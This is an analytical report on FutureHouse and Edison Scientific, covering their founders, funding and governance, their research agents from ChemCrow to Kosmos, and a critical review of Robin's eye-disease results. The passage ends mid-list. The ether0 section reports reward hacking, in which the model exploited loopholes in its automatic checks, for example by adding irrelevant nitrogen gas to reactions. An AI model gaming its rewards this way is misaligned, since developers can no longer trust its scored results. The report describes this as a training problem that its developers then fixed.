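# FutureHouse and Edison Scientific: their leaders, their AI scientists and their views on risk

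## Who runs FutureHouse and Edison Scientific, and how the two are tied

FutureHouse is a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco that builds AI systems to automate scientific research, mainly in biology. Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded it in 2023, and most of its money has come from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In November 2025 the founders formed a company, Edison Scientific, out of part of the laboratory's staff and technology. Edison took over the laboratory's main product. It sells Kosmos, an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses, to drug companies and other researchers. Rodriques is chief executive and a director of both organisations. The founders have published little about the terms of the spinout.

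### The founders and their posts

Rodriques is a physicist and bioengineer. According to Edison Scientific's team page, he invented techniques for spatial transcriptomics (measuring which genes are active at each point in a tissue), brain mapping, gene therapy and nanofabrication, and briefly ran a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London before starting FutureHouse.

White was a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester, where he worked on machine learning and statistical mechanics. In October 2022 he was red-teaming GPT-4, probing it for faults and dangers before its release. GPT-4 is a language model, an AI system trained on text to write text and code. White told Bryan Duoto in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, an interview Asimov Press published in March 2025, that he and his collaborators found such a model gave much better chemistry answers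 when it could use calculators and chemistry software. This work led to ChemCrow, one of the first agents in chemistry, which came out as a preprint in April 2023. An agent is a language model that uses tools to finish a task in steps.

White is now Edison's chief technology officer. His position at the nonprofit, FutureHouse, is less clear. He was its head of science in 2024, and in November 2025 the founders wrote that they would both run both organizations, but Edison's team page lists no current FutureHouse title for him. Rodriques was still speaking as Edison's chief executive at the end of October 2026.

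### Founding and funding

Rodriques began planning an AI scientist shortly before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, by sorting research tasks into those that are easy for people and those that are easy for AI models. FutureHouse launched in September 2023 and was publicly announced that November. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) credited three other people with helping to build it, all of whom sat on its board in 2024. Adam Marblestone is a neuroscientist who had earlier developed the idea of a "focused research organisation" with Rodriques. Tom Kalil is a former White House science official who later worked for Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures. Tony Kulesa has been a biotechnology investor at the venture firm Pillar VC.

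A focused research organisation is a nonprofit for projects too large for a university laboratory and unsuited to a company. Rodriques told Duoto that FutureHouse is very much one in this sense. The original model also had conditions meant to appeal to certain funders. Funding would last five years, at a set scale, and be tied to milestones. FutureHouse has no five-year limit, and its founders did not write clear milestones because in 2023 they could not say what building an AI scientist would involve. This gave them room to change course, but it also means outsiders have no published list of targets to hold them to.

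FutureHouse says Schmidt is its primary funder. Its 2024 tax return, republished by the site Siviq, shows that it took in $24.1 million over 2023 and 2024, excluding investment income, and that at least $21.2 million of this came from large donors. The public copy of the return, Form 990, leaves out donors' names, but Impala's *FUTURE HOUSE INC*, a profile written for grantmakers, lists three sources: the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, Good Ventures (the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna) and a donor-advised fund. Impala also lists a grant of more than $10 million arriving in 2024, but that year's return shows $3.0 million of contributions. The most likely explanation is that FutureHouse booked a $10 million pledge as income in 2023 and collected it a year later.

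FutureHouse had revenue of $20.1 million and expenses of $2.5 million in 2023, according to Lucido Data's figures from the earlier return. In 2024, revenue was $4.5 million and expenses were $9.5 million. The laboratory ended that year with $11.8 million in cash, enough for about fifteen months of spending at the 2024 rate. Schmidt or others may have given more since, but the cash balance is relevant to the founders' case for outside capital.

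### What FutureHouse means by an AI scientist

FutureHouse's *We're building an AI scientist*, the laboratory's main web page, describes four layers. The bottom layer consists of tools, which are predictive models such as AlphaFold (which predicts protein structures), software interfaces and laboratory experiments. The second layer consists of assistants, agents that carry out a task someone has specified, such as finding every example of X in the literature. The third layer is the AI scientist. It works in a loop, building a model of what is known in an area, drawing hypotheses from it, and revising it when new data come in. The top layer is a human, who supplies what FutureHouse calls a quest, such as finding out how the human brain works or becoming able to deliver any gene to any cell in the body.

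The page also says FutureHouse will count the AI scientist as built when a person can give a system a quest and the system comes up with hypotheses, conducts experiments, analyses the data and writes a paper on the findings. This is a demanding test, especially the requirement to conduct experiments. Yet the founders also use "AI Scientist" as a name for what they already have. The same page credits "our AI Scientist" with doing in one day what takes human scientists six months. In November 2025, however, Rodriques and White described their original vision of an AI scientist as feeling "immediately within reach", so presumably they had not yet reached it. When either organisation uses the phrase, it could mean the goal or the product.

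### The spinout

In the March 2025 interview, Duoto asked whether a for-profit offshoot was likely. Rodriques thought so. He said that at some point there would be so much commercial demand that they would have to spin out a company, and that universities do this all the time. Later in the interview, he said FutureHouse was a nonprofit because he did not want to end up in a "commercialization cycle" or let commercial work affect the quality of the technology.

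The two statements are compatible, because a nonprofit can keep its research apart from the market by leaving sales to another organization. Whether that protects the technology depends on which organization ends up with it.

FutureHouse opened a public platform for its agents in May 2025. The founders say they then received many requests for higher usage limits that they could not meet, and that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies contacted them. They announced Edison on 5 November 2025. They wrote that building a product, taking payments and supporting customers was not the right use of philanthropic funds, and that a company could raise more capital for those purposes, and raise it faster. They argued that the donations could then go to basic research that nobody else would fund.

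Part of the staff moved to Edison; the founders did not say how many or who. The platform moved too, and Kosmos is Edison's product. Simplify's *Edison Scientific*, a job-board profile, puts the company at 51 to 200 people. FutureHouse's own site gives its staff as "somewhere between 10 and 20", with a warning that the number may be old. FutureHouse had reported 29 employees for 2024. The nonprofit keeps fundamental biology, which it does by pairing AI systems with human scientists, as well as fellowships and what Edison calls educational access.

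So the technology that Rodriques wanted to shield in March is now largely inside the company. In their November statement, the founders give a good answer to who should pay for customer support. They say much less about how to keep the research free of commercial pressure, beyond promising that Edison would keep a generous free tier for scientists.

### Edison's investors and customers

On 18 December 2025, Edison announced $70 million in seed funding, the first large round a young company raises. Rodriques and White (2025) wrote in *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science* that Triatomic Capital, Spark Capital and an unnamed "major US institutional biotech investor" led the round. Pillar VC and Susa Ventures, which had backed the company at its founding, invested again, as did several smaller funds and a group of individuals that included the unnamed chief executives of more than one leading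 AI laboratory. Preqin's investment-database entry, *Edison Scientific, Inc*, lists a slightly lower figure, $65.89 million in November.

Bloomberg's Rachel Metz reported a valuation of $250 million. The round's investors bought about 28% of the company if that figure includes the new money, or about 22% if it doesn't. The rest belongs to some mix of founders, staff and earlier backers, and possibly FutureHouse. In autumn 2026, Simplify still listed this as Edison's only round.

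The first big customer agreement of 2026 came on 19 May, with the drug company Incyte. In *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, Rodriques (2026) announced that Incyte would build Kosmos into its research. *Incyte Partners with Edison Scientific to Integrate AI Across Drug Discovery* (BioPharm International, 2026) lists the starting points as target discovery (finding the molecule in the body that a drug should act on), target validation and translational biology (linking laboratory findings to patients).

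The same announcement bears on the worry of March 2025. In the text that Simplify reproduces, Rodriques wrote that Edison had redesigned Kosmos to meet the needs of Incyte and future drug-industry partners. New features included training the underlying models on a partner's private data for that partner's benefit. Edison also reduced the free tier. In December the founders had promised academics and students 650 credits a month "indefinitely", though they warned that they might not manage it forever. That covered three Kosmos runs a month at 200 credits each. Five months later Edison replaced the monthly credits with a single grant of 2,000, enough for ten runs, and access to the old version of Kosmos was to last only a limited time. Edison said that a new academic tier would follow within months. Its simpler agents stayed open to everyone, with ten free credits a month.

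None of this is scandalous for a company with investors and limited computing capacity, but it shows that commercial demand was setting the direction of the main system within a year of the spinout. Rodriques had said nonprofit status was meant to prevent roughly that.

On 29 June 2026 Edison Scientific (2026) announced a partnership with Population Health Partners, an investment firm that creates biotechnology companies. The firm's best-known company is Metsera, an obesity-drug maker that Pfizer bought in a deal worth up to $10 billion. The partners intend to use Kosmos at every stage from choosing an opportunity to preparing documents for regulators. They have begun with a drug already in clinical trials, which they think could matter to 10% of the world's population, and name cardiovascular disease, inflammatory lung disease and gastrointestinal diseases as further areas. In the press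 release, Edison does not disclose the financial terms or whether it will own shares in the companies it helps to create. Owning shares would give it a stake in drug programmes that its own system has assessed.

Pfizer followed on 29 October, with an agreement to use Kosmos across its research and development, including in cancer and immunology.

### Checking the governance

When they announced Edison, Rodriques and White wrote that they would run both organisations "for the time being", with "strict controls" against self-dealing and private benefit. Self-dealing here means using a charity's assets to enrich the people who run it or their businesses. In a spinout, the obvious risk is that the company pays the charity too little for what it takes over. FutureHouse had spent donated money on a platform, code and a trained team, and much of that then moved to Edison, in which the founders presumably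 hold shares. A fair arrangement might give the nonprofit shares, a licence fee or free use of the technology. In their statement, the founders did not mention what FutureHouse received or describe the controls.

The 2024 return shows how the nonprofit worked just before the split. FutureHouse had four voting directors, Rodriques, Marblestone, Kalil and Kulesa, and reported the last three as independent. Those three were unpaid and spent an average of 15 minutes a week each on the job. No outside member or shareholder could appoint directors or veto the board's decisions, so whatever influence Schmidt had, it did not include a formal vote. FutureHouse paid White $485,370 and Rodriques $425,206. It had a written conflict-of-interest policy under which the board reviews any reported conflict, approves a plan for managing it and oversees the plan.

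Much therefore depends on three part-time directors. Whether a director counts as "independent" on this form depends mostly on pay and business dealings with the charity, a standard that was easy to meet in 2024, when Edison did not exist. Pillar VC has since become an early investor in Edison, and if Kulesa still works at Pillar and still sits on FutureHouse's board, he has an interest on both sides of any deal between FutureHouse and Edison. He could recuse himself from such decisions, which is the usual remedy. Neither organisation has mentioned the matter in its announcements.

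FutureHouse's 2025 tax return should settle some of this. With the usual extension, it was due in mid-November 2026, but returns often take months to reach the public databases, and the latest on Siviq is still the one for 2024. Readers can look for the 2025 return under FutureHouse's tax number, 88-3221427, which is also listed on Charity Navigator's page *Future House Inc*, or ask FutureHouse for a copy.

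| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Who sits on FutureHouse's board now, and what does it pay the founders? | Form 990, Part VII |
| Did money or property pass between FutureHouse and Edison? | Schedule L, if FutureHouse's insiders own more than 35% of Edison; Schedule R, if one body controls the other or the same people control both |
| Does FutureHouse own part of Edison? | The balance sheet and Schedule D; Schedule R for a controlling stake |
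| What are the rules on conflicts? | The policy itself, which FutureHouse undertakes to provide on request |
| Who sits on Edison's board? | Form D, the notice that companies usually file with the US securities regulator after a private share sale |

Because of those ownership thresholds, a blank Schedule L or R would not prove that nothing passed between the two. But on California's yearly renewal form, the RRF-1, charities must say whether they had any financial transaction with an entity in which a director has a financial interest, however small the holding. Edison is a private company, so public filings may not show what it pays its two founders or how its shares are divided among them, the investors and perhaps the nonprofit. For those figures, outsiders depend on what the founders choose to publish.

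## How their research agents are built, from PaperQA to Kosmos

Rodriques and White first planned separate AI tools for literature search, data analysis and hypothesis generation, according to MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*. Since then, FutureHouse and Edison have mostly built larger systems that combine such tools. The language models in these systems improved so much that many of the hand-built components around the models became unnecessary, and Edison began removing them in 2026.

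### Language models with hand-made tools

White's group built ChemCrow, the first of these agents, with chemists at the Swiss university EPFL and at IBM. At the time, GPT-4 was unreliable at exact operations, such as multiplying two five-digit numbers or turning a compound's systematic name into its structure. Bran, Cox and colleagues therefore gave the model 18 expert-designed tools, including literature search, a reaction planner and a link to IBM's robotic chemistry platform (*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, 2023).

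The prompt lists each tool with its purpose and the input it expects. GPT-4 writes a thought about the state of the task, then names a tool and an input. Text generation pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and returns the result to GPT-4 as an observation. The cycle repeats until GPT-4 gives a final answer. When a user asked ChemCrow to synthesize an insect repellent, it found the molecule DEET, planned the reaction and sent the procedure to IBM's platform. If the platform's checks flagged a fault, such as too little solvent, ChemCrow could revise the procedure and resubmit it without human help.

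PaperQA applies the same pattern to reading. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes its second version, PaperQA2, which has four tools. Paper Search turns a question into keywords and fetches candidate papers, which the system splits into passages. Gather Evidence ranks the passages by similarity to the question, then has a language model summarise each of the top 30 and score its relevance. Citation Traversal looks for more papers in the references of the most relevant ones and among later papers that cite them. Generate Answer uses the best summaries to write an answer with citations.

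The agent chooses the order of its steps and can go back to an earlier one. *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about a fluorescent protein. The first search turned up one paper, so the agent tried broader keywords and found two more. When the developers replaced these choices with a fixed sequence of steps, accuracy fell.

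In January 2023, PaperQA did about half as well as people on questions about the literature. White told Duoto that its performance then almost doubled over about a year, without any breakthrough in the algorithm, because of better parsing (extracting usable text from PDF files) and better tools for finding open-access papers. FutureHouse's later tests support only part of this. Skarlinski and colleagues found that a more sophisticated parser made no significant difference to PaperQA2's accuracy on such questions, although it did help with tables. The step that summarises and scores passages made a large difference. However, they tested a later system than the one White described, and most of their questions had answers in the running text, which a crude parser handles well enough. He may still be right, but I would put more weight on access to papers than on parsing.

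PaperQA3, the successor to PaperQA2, came out in February 2026. White, Braza and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing PaperQA3* that it reads figures and tables as well as text, and checks whether a journal is predatory or a manuscript has been retracted. They also let the language model inspect documents itself and choose when to answer, because modern models no longer needed PaperQA2's constrained loop.

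### Training an agent, and training a chemist

ChemCrow and PaperQA2 each combine a general language model with prompts and tools, without training the model for the task. Aviary, which FutureHouse released in December 2024, is software for training the model as well. It depends on a division that White (2025) describes in a slide from *Automating Literature Research*: the agent makes decisions and can learn, while the environment holds the tools and the current state of the task and does not learn.

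*Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) defines a scientific task as a "language decision process". This is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning, in which the actions and observations are text. After action *a* in state *s*, a transition function T(s′|s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards. "Partially observable" means the agent does not see the whole state. When the agent runs code, for example, the state includes every file and software version on the computer, but the agent sees only the output message.

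Aviary came with five environments. Two use existing sets of school mathematics and general-knowledge questions. In the three scientific ones, the agent manipulates DNA constructs for cloning, answers questions from research papers, or proposes mutations to make a protein more stable. The team trained models by expert iteration, in which the agent attempts many tasks, the developers fine-tune the model on the attempts that earn a high enough reward, and the cycle repeats. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, succeeded too rarely to learn this way from scratch, so the team first trained it on existing successful attempts. With this training and a majority vote over several tries, it outscored human experts and much larger models on the DNA and literature tasks. So a small laboratory could get expert-level results on narrow tasks from a cheap model if it could build the environment and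 score the outcome.

In June 2025, FutureHouse released ether0, a model it had trained to reason about chemistry. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which started from an open model with 24 billion parameters made by the French company Mistral. ether0 writes out its reasoning and answers with a molecule or a reaction in SMILES, a notation that represents chemical structures as text. The 640,730 training problems include proposing a molecule with a given formula, changing a molecule to make it more soluble, and finding a one-step route to a target from ingredients chemists can buy. A program can check the answers, sometimes using another predictive model.

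The team first fine-tuned the model on 14,021 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They kept examples with wrong answers because the aim at this stage was to teach the model to reason before answering. They then used reinforcement learning to train seven specialist models on different groups of tasks, and fine-tuned a single generalist on the specialists' correct answers. Finally, they trained the generalist with reinforcement learning on all the tasks.

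In the reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of G answers to each problem. An answer usually earns a reward *r* of 1 if it is correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then gives answer *i* an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

and adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer in a group is right, or every one is wrong, the advantages are all zero and the model learns almost nothing. Such groups could make up 90% of a training batch. The team therefore kept a store of problems that the model had recently solved only some of the time, and drew on it for later batches.

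A model trained with automatic checks can also learn to exploit them. According to the notes for *Automating Science*, Latent Space's January 2026 podcast interview with White, the model kept finding loopholes in the rewards. At one point it added nitrogen gas to its reactions, which anyone can buy but which played no part in the chemistry. To close the loophole, White built what the notes call a "ridiculous catalog" of purchasable compounds.

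ether0 never became an agent. Its training did not cover the use of tools, and it cost the model its ability to hold a conversation. Narayanan and colleagues left the job of combining chemical reasoning with tool use for later. Robin and Kosmos came from the other line of work, in which general language models use tools.

### Robin: from a disease to a revised hypothesis

Robin, announced in May 2025, was FutureHouse's first attempt to link its separate agents into something like the scientific method. It uses three agents (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Robin*). Crow writes concise literature summaries and Falcon writes long ones; both are built on PaperQA2. Finch analyses experimental data by writing and running code in a Jupyter notebook, a document that keeps code, results and comments together.

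A user enters the name of a disease. Robin writes general questions about it, sends them to Crow, and uses the answers to propose ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. For each mechanism, Crow prepares a report on a way to model it in cells and an assay, or laboratory test, for trying out drugs. A language model ranks the reports by comparing them in pairs, and Robin bases its strategy on the top-ranked one. Robin then proposes 30 drugs through a similar process. Falcon evaluates each drug, and another round of paired comparisons ranks them.

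The team tried this on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested an assay to measure this. Researchers then did much of the work. They picked the top five drug candidates, substituted fluorescent beads for the cell debris Robin had suggested, ran the experiment, and uploaded the data with a prompt naming the analysis they wanted. Because Finch can reach different results from the same data, Robin can launch ten separate Finch rollouts (complete runs of an agent on one task) and look for a consensus. Robin used the first results to suggest a follow-up experiment and a new list of drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them.

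In this lab-in-the-loop setup, the AI proposes an experiment, people carry it out, and the results shape the next proposal. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the key intellectual steps as fully automated, which overstates the automation a little. They report that Robin gave only outlines of experiments and that Finch relied heavily on prompts written by experts in the field. Ghareeb (2026) announced in an Edison note, also titled *Robin*, that *Nature* had published the study on 19 May 2026.

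### One run of the original Kosmos

Robin's agents shared little information with one another. A language model can take in only so much text at once, and Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in *Announcing Kosmos*, named this as the main limit on earlier AI scientists. Kosmos, launched with Edison in November 2025, works around this limit with a world model, a shared record of findings that the system keeps updating and uses to pick its next tasks. Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of our Platform Agents*, say that the platform's separate agents form the core of Kosmos. These include Edison's literature agent and Finch's successor, which Edison Scientific describes in *Introducing Edison Analysis* as the engine for data analysis in Kosmos.

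A scientist starts a run by giving Kosmos an objective and a dataset. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten literature and analysis tasks in parallel, with a separate agent on each (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). Kosmos adds summaries of the results to the world model, then queries it to propose tasks for the next cycle. The published runs lasted up to 12 hours and 20 cycles. When Kosmos determines that the objective is complete, it writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or the notebook containing the analysis.

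In one run, Kosmos tried to find chemical changes that might explain why cooling protects the brains of mice. It first checked the data and compared the levels of substances in cooled and uncooled animals. The differences pointed to nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. A literature agent then looked for evidence that cells recycle nucleotides to save energy in the cold, and further analysis tested the rival explanation that the cells were making new ones.

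An average run has 166 analysis rollouts, which run 42,000 lines of code in total, and 36 literature rollouts, which read 1,500 papers. That is about 250 lines per analysis rollout and 42 papers per literature rollout. No single rollout is very large, so the depth of a run depends on how well the world model connects them.

Weeks of attempts failed because reading papers was not enough, and the team succeeded only after adding data analysis to the loop, according to notes from Latent Space, which liken the world model to a code repository for scientific knowledge. This makes sense because a dataset can contradict a hypothesis, while a search for supporting papers often won't. The original Kosmos used only existing data, and the dataset was fixed at the start. It was fast because it didn't wait for people to run new experiments, as Robin did. But it therefore did not meet the laboratory's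 own definition of an AI scientist, which includes conducting experiments.

### The 2026 redesign

The original Kosmos took one prompt and worked on it alone, however small the question. When someone asked whether it was safe to take two Claritin allergy pills in a day, it used patents and clinical trial results to build a complex model of how the drug moves through the body (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026, *How We Built Kosmos*).

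The new version is a persistent agent that can simply reply, discuss the approach, accept corrections during the work and send an email the next day if a relevant paper appears. In April, *How to build agents for scientific discovery in 2026* (White, 2026) described it as the "Kosmos world model plus a coding agent". Edison opened a beta version that month and presented the finished design in May.

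The larger change is that the new agent has essentially one tool, which runs code. To search a database or fit a statistical model, it writes a program. ChemCrow chose from 18 tools, and the original Kosmos sent each task to an agent with its own hand-made set. White and colleagues say they used special tools in the early years because language models could not write code, and that by 2026 the models wrote it well enough to make those tools unnecessary. Edison's engineers now maintain a shared library of well-documented software, which the agent explores much as a new programmer would. The library holds some of the expert knowledge that used to go into tools. Some specialised services remain, including one that predicts protein structures.

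For larger jobs, Kosmos starts subagents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The subagents share a file system, so ten of them can explore ten hypotheses at once and leave their results there for the main agent. Some sandboxes have graphics processors because the work can include training new predictive models.

An agent that can write and run any program is harder to secure than one with 18 known tools, especially when it works with a drug company's unpublished data. Edison built the platform to run on a customer's premises, with little or no data leaving the site. It hosts its own copies of the software packages that agents may install, which reduces the risk of a tampered download. Passwords and access keys never enter the sandbox. When the agent calls a protected service, a separate program adds the credentials to the outgoing request, so an agent that malfunctioned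 or followed malicious instructions in a document would have no keys to leak.

The published evaluation of Kosmos dates from November 2025, so it covers the old design. In their account of the redesign, White and colleagues do not give comparable figures for the new design or say whether every statement in its reports must still cite a paper or notebook.

### What remains specific to Edison

In his April slides, White said one advantage of agents that only write code is that they get better at everyone's tasks when the underlying models get better at coding. Edison Scientific advertises Kosmos as "model agnostic", able to use the best models as they appear. Relying on those models is also a commercial problem for Edison, because most of them come from companies that can build science agents themselves.

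Other AI companies are also working on AI for scientific research. Google's AI co-scientist proposed hypotheses in 2025 but, as Mitchener and colleagues pointed out, did not analyse experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) discusses agents for the whole process, from proposing hypotheses to designing experiments. Since October 2025, Anthropic has offered Claude for Life Sciences, which connects its models to research databases and laboratory software. Edison now tests general models on work close to its own. For its BixBench3 benchmark, it had 13 of them build complete analyses from the raw data of published biology papers.

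Edison's best public example of what Kosmos adds is a pair of models for reading molecules in patents, released in July 2026. A drug patent usually covers a family of related compounds. It shows them in a drawing called a Markush structure, which has a fixed scaffold and labelled positions where different chemical groups may go. Specialists compare these drawings with a proposed drug by hand, which is slow and expensive. MarkushGlyph converts an image of the drawing into text that a computer can search. A smaller model, OCSRGlyph, does the same for drawings of single molecules.

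Andonian and Narayanan (2026) write in *Translating Chemical Structures* that staff and Kosmos worked together on framing the problem, proposing hypotheses and running experiments. They credit Kosmos with independently proposing several key ideas, including giving OCSRGlyph extra training examples of chiral molecules, which have distinct left- and right-handed forms, and scoring answers on Markush structures more strictly. In *Announcing Edison Advances*, White, Skarlinski and Hinks (2026) call the project an example of an AI scientist "autonomously speeding up" part of drug discovery, but say in the same paragraph that research staff directed it.

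The first idea clearly worked, though giving a model more examples of what it gets wrong is a standard remedy. Andonian, Rodriques and colleagues (2026), in *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph*, found that accuracy on single molecules stayed near 90% without the extra examples and reached 93.8% with the full set, against 92.0% for the best earlier system. The stricter score is a sensible correction, since the old one did not penalise features the model invented. Andonian and Narayanan write that MarkushGlyph's lead is especially large under this score. That is true on the two smaller test sets, but on the largest, with 878 drawings, the stricter score reduces the lead for a single attempt from 4.5 percentage points to 1.

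General models did much worse at the task. GPT-5.6 Sol read between 20% and 41% of the drawings correctly under the older score, depending on the test set, while MarkushGlyph read about 60%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored below 6%, though a short explanation of the output format raised its score to 26% on the largest set. These results are good evidence for training small specialised models but weaker evidence for Kosmos, because Andonian and colleagues tested whether general models could read the drawings, not whether a general coding agent with the same staff could have built MarkushGlyph. The project was also unusually well suited to automation because experiments were quick and each one produced a score, conditions that are rare in drug research. MarkushGlyph will not keep competitors out, because it is a fine-tuned version of an open model from Alibaba and Edison has released the weights, data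 and code for anyone to use.

Edison's more durable advantages are probably its collection of documents and its experience of installing agents inside drug companies and connecting them to private data. White put the collection at 175 million full-text papers and 120 million patents. It matters if access to papers helped PaperQA as much as he says, although a large AI company could assemble a similar one. White and colleagues say the on-premises version of Kosmos can use no external services, but they do not name the language model it runs on. Unless the customer has a private arrangement to use a leading closed model, Edison would have to supply an open one, and the most security-conscious customers might then get a weaker Kosmos.

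## How to judge the discoveries claimed for Robin and Kosmos

### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmark scores are the easiest claims to check, because a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. FutureHouse wrote two relevant benchmarks, LitQA and LAB-Bench. LitQA consists of multiple-choice questions about details in biology papers. Its second version has 248 questions whose answers are in the body of a paper rather than its abstract, and test-takers may decline to answer if they lack information. LAB-Bench, released in 2024, includes these questions among more than 2,400. The rest cover figures, tables, databases, laboratory protocols, and DNA and protein sequences.

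The word "superhuman" in the title of the 2024 PaperQA2 paper is based partly on LitQA results. Skarlinski and colleagues found that PaperQA2 was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered, and the biologists they paid were right on 73.8% of theirs. When unanswered questions are counted too, PaperQA2 scored 66.0% and the biologists 67.7%, so the agent gave fewer wrong answers but about as many right ones. In March 2025 White put the biologists at about 67% and the agents at 90%. If both figures cover all the questions, the agents were scoring well above the biologists within six months.

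General models have also done well. As early as October 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83% on the protocol questions in LAB-Bench, compared with 79% for people.

White himself has compared such questions to trivia, and the comparison is fair because somebody has already published every answer. A high score is good evidence that an agent can find a fact, but little evidence that it can come up with an idea worth testing.

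### Robin's experiments on eye cells

Robin's main test was on dry age-related macular degeneration (AMD), in which the centre of the retina slowly wastes away. A layer of cells called the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) normally engulfs the fragments that light-sensing cells shed every day. This process, phagocytosis, weakens with age, and weakens more in people with AMD. Robin proposed looking for drugs that strengthen it.

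FutureHouse's researchers tested the drugs on ARPE-19, a standard laboratory line of human RPE cells. They treated the cells with a drug, or with only the solvent DMSO as a control. After an hour they added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and three hours later they measured each cell's glow. The best drug in the first round was Y-27632, a research compound that blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. In the second round it was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved for glaucoma.

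The reported size of ripasudil's effect depends on who did the analysis. In their May 2025 preprint, Ghareeb and colleagues reported that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over the control, based on an analysis by Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent. They gave the figure from a human analysis, 1.75-fold, in parentheses. The human analyst also subtracted background glow, but the preprint describes the glow as minimal, so subtracting it does not explain the gap. A later summary, *Put the Lab in the Loop*, gives 1.89-fold for Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold for the human one, so the team seems to have revised the larger number.

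The lower figure also weakens a second claim, that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues took this as a sign that Robin could improve its hypotheses from one round to the next. But *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports a nearly twofold effect for Y-27632, about the same as ripasudil's. The researchers had used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, 100 micromolar against 20, and acknowledged that a proper comparison would need more doses and longer exposure. An increase of about 1.8-fold is still a useful laboratory result, but it is weak evidence that the second round improved on the first.

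The preprint's text describes tests of five treatments and then ten more, but its list of concentrations has 21 compounds, which make 20 treatments because the researchers gave two of the compounds together. The larger number fits the launch post, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), which describes ten drugs in the first round. The hits are therefore best counted as coming from about 20 attempts.

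One of the 20 was KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cell's daily clock. The preprint did not single it out, but it is the second hit in the *Nature* paper of May 2026. In an update to their post that month, Rodriques and colleagues wrote that KL001 had never been used in humans or proposed for AMD. It may be a more original idea than ripasudil, but it is much further from use in patients, since doctors already prescribe ripasudil for the eye.

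The researchers also replaced natural cell debris with beads made from the bacterium *E. coli*, because these were available. RPE cells recognise the natural debris through particular receptors, so a drug that makes them swallow more beads might do less to help them swallow debris.

Mao and Finnemann (2021), in *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity*, had used real fragments. In rat RPE cells that lacked one of these receptors, Y-27632 increased uptake 2.6-fold. In normal cells, it did not affect how the cup-shaped structures that engulf the fragments formed. This suggests ROCK inhibitors help most when a particular signal is missing, which may or may not be the problem in dry AMD.

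Robin also proposed RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, to find out how the drug worked. Finch found that the gene *ABCA1*, which makes a pump that moves fats out of cells, was three times as active in treated cells. The adjusted p-value was about 10⁻⁸³, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the result does not show that *ABCA1* causes the increase in phagocytosis, and Ghareeb and colleagues noted that anything that makes cells engulf more might also raise *ABCA1* activity. They could have tested whether *ABCA1* is the cause by blocking it and giving the drug again, but they describe no such experiment in the preprint. In the abstract they present the sequencing as an explanation of how ripasudil works, although the cells they sequenced had received Y-27632.

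### From "novel treatment" to "promising candidates"

In the preprint's abstract, the team claimed to have identified "a novel treatment" for dry AMD. The *Nature* abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026) reproduces, has "promising therapeutic candidates" instead. The team also replaced the claim that Robin had "validated" ripasudil with a claim to have confirmed that ripasudil and KL001 work in vitro, meaning in cells outside the body. The new wording is much better, but the abstract's last sentence still calls Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" such candidates, which is too strong for tests on cells.

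The evidence had also improved by May 2026, when Ghareeb and colleagues announced that the published study included validation in primary human RPE cells. These cells come from human tissue and are usually a better guide to the body than an old laboratory cell line.

That is still a long way from a treatment. Every experiment in the preprint was on cultured cells, and Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), notes that the drugs would need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Animal studies would have to show that ripasudil slows the loss of retinal cells and that enough of it reaches the back of the eye, since glaucoma drops act mainly at the front. Ripasudil's safety record in glaucoma patients could shorten the path to a trial, but it doesn't show whether the drug would help against AMD.

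### Was the idea obvious?

Konrad Kording, a University of Pennsylvania neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told Tran in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that anyone in the field would have known that treating dry AMD with ROCK inhibitors was a meaningful hypothesis. FutureHouse's team replied that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed it, and that the idea would have been very hard to reach without their agents.

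The earlier literature mostly supports Kording:

- Yamaguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Rho-Kinase/ROCK as a Potential Drug Target for Vitreoretinal Diseases*, have a section on ROCK as a target for AMD, though much of their evidence concerns the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow and leak.
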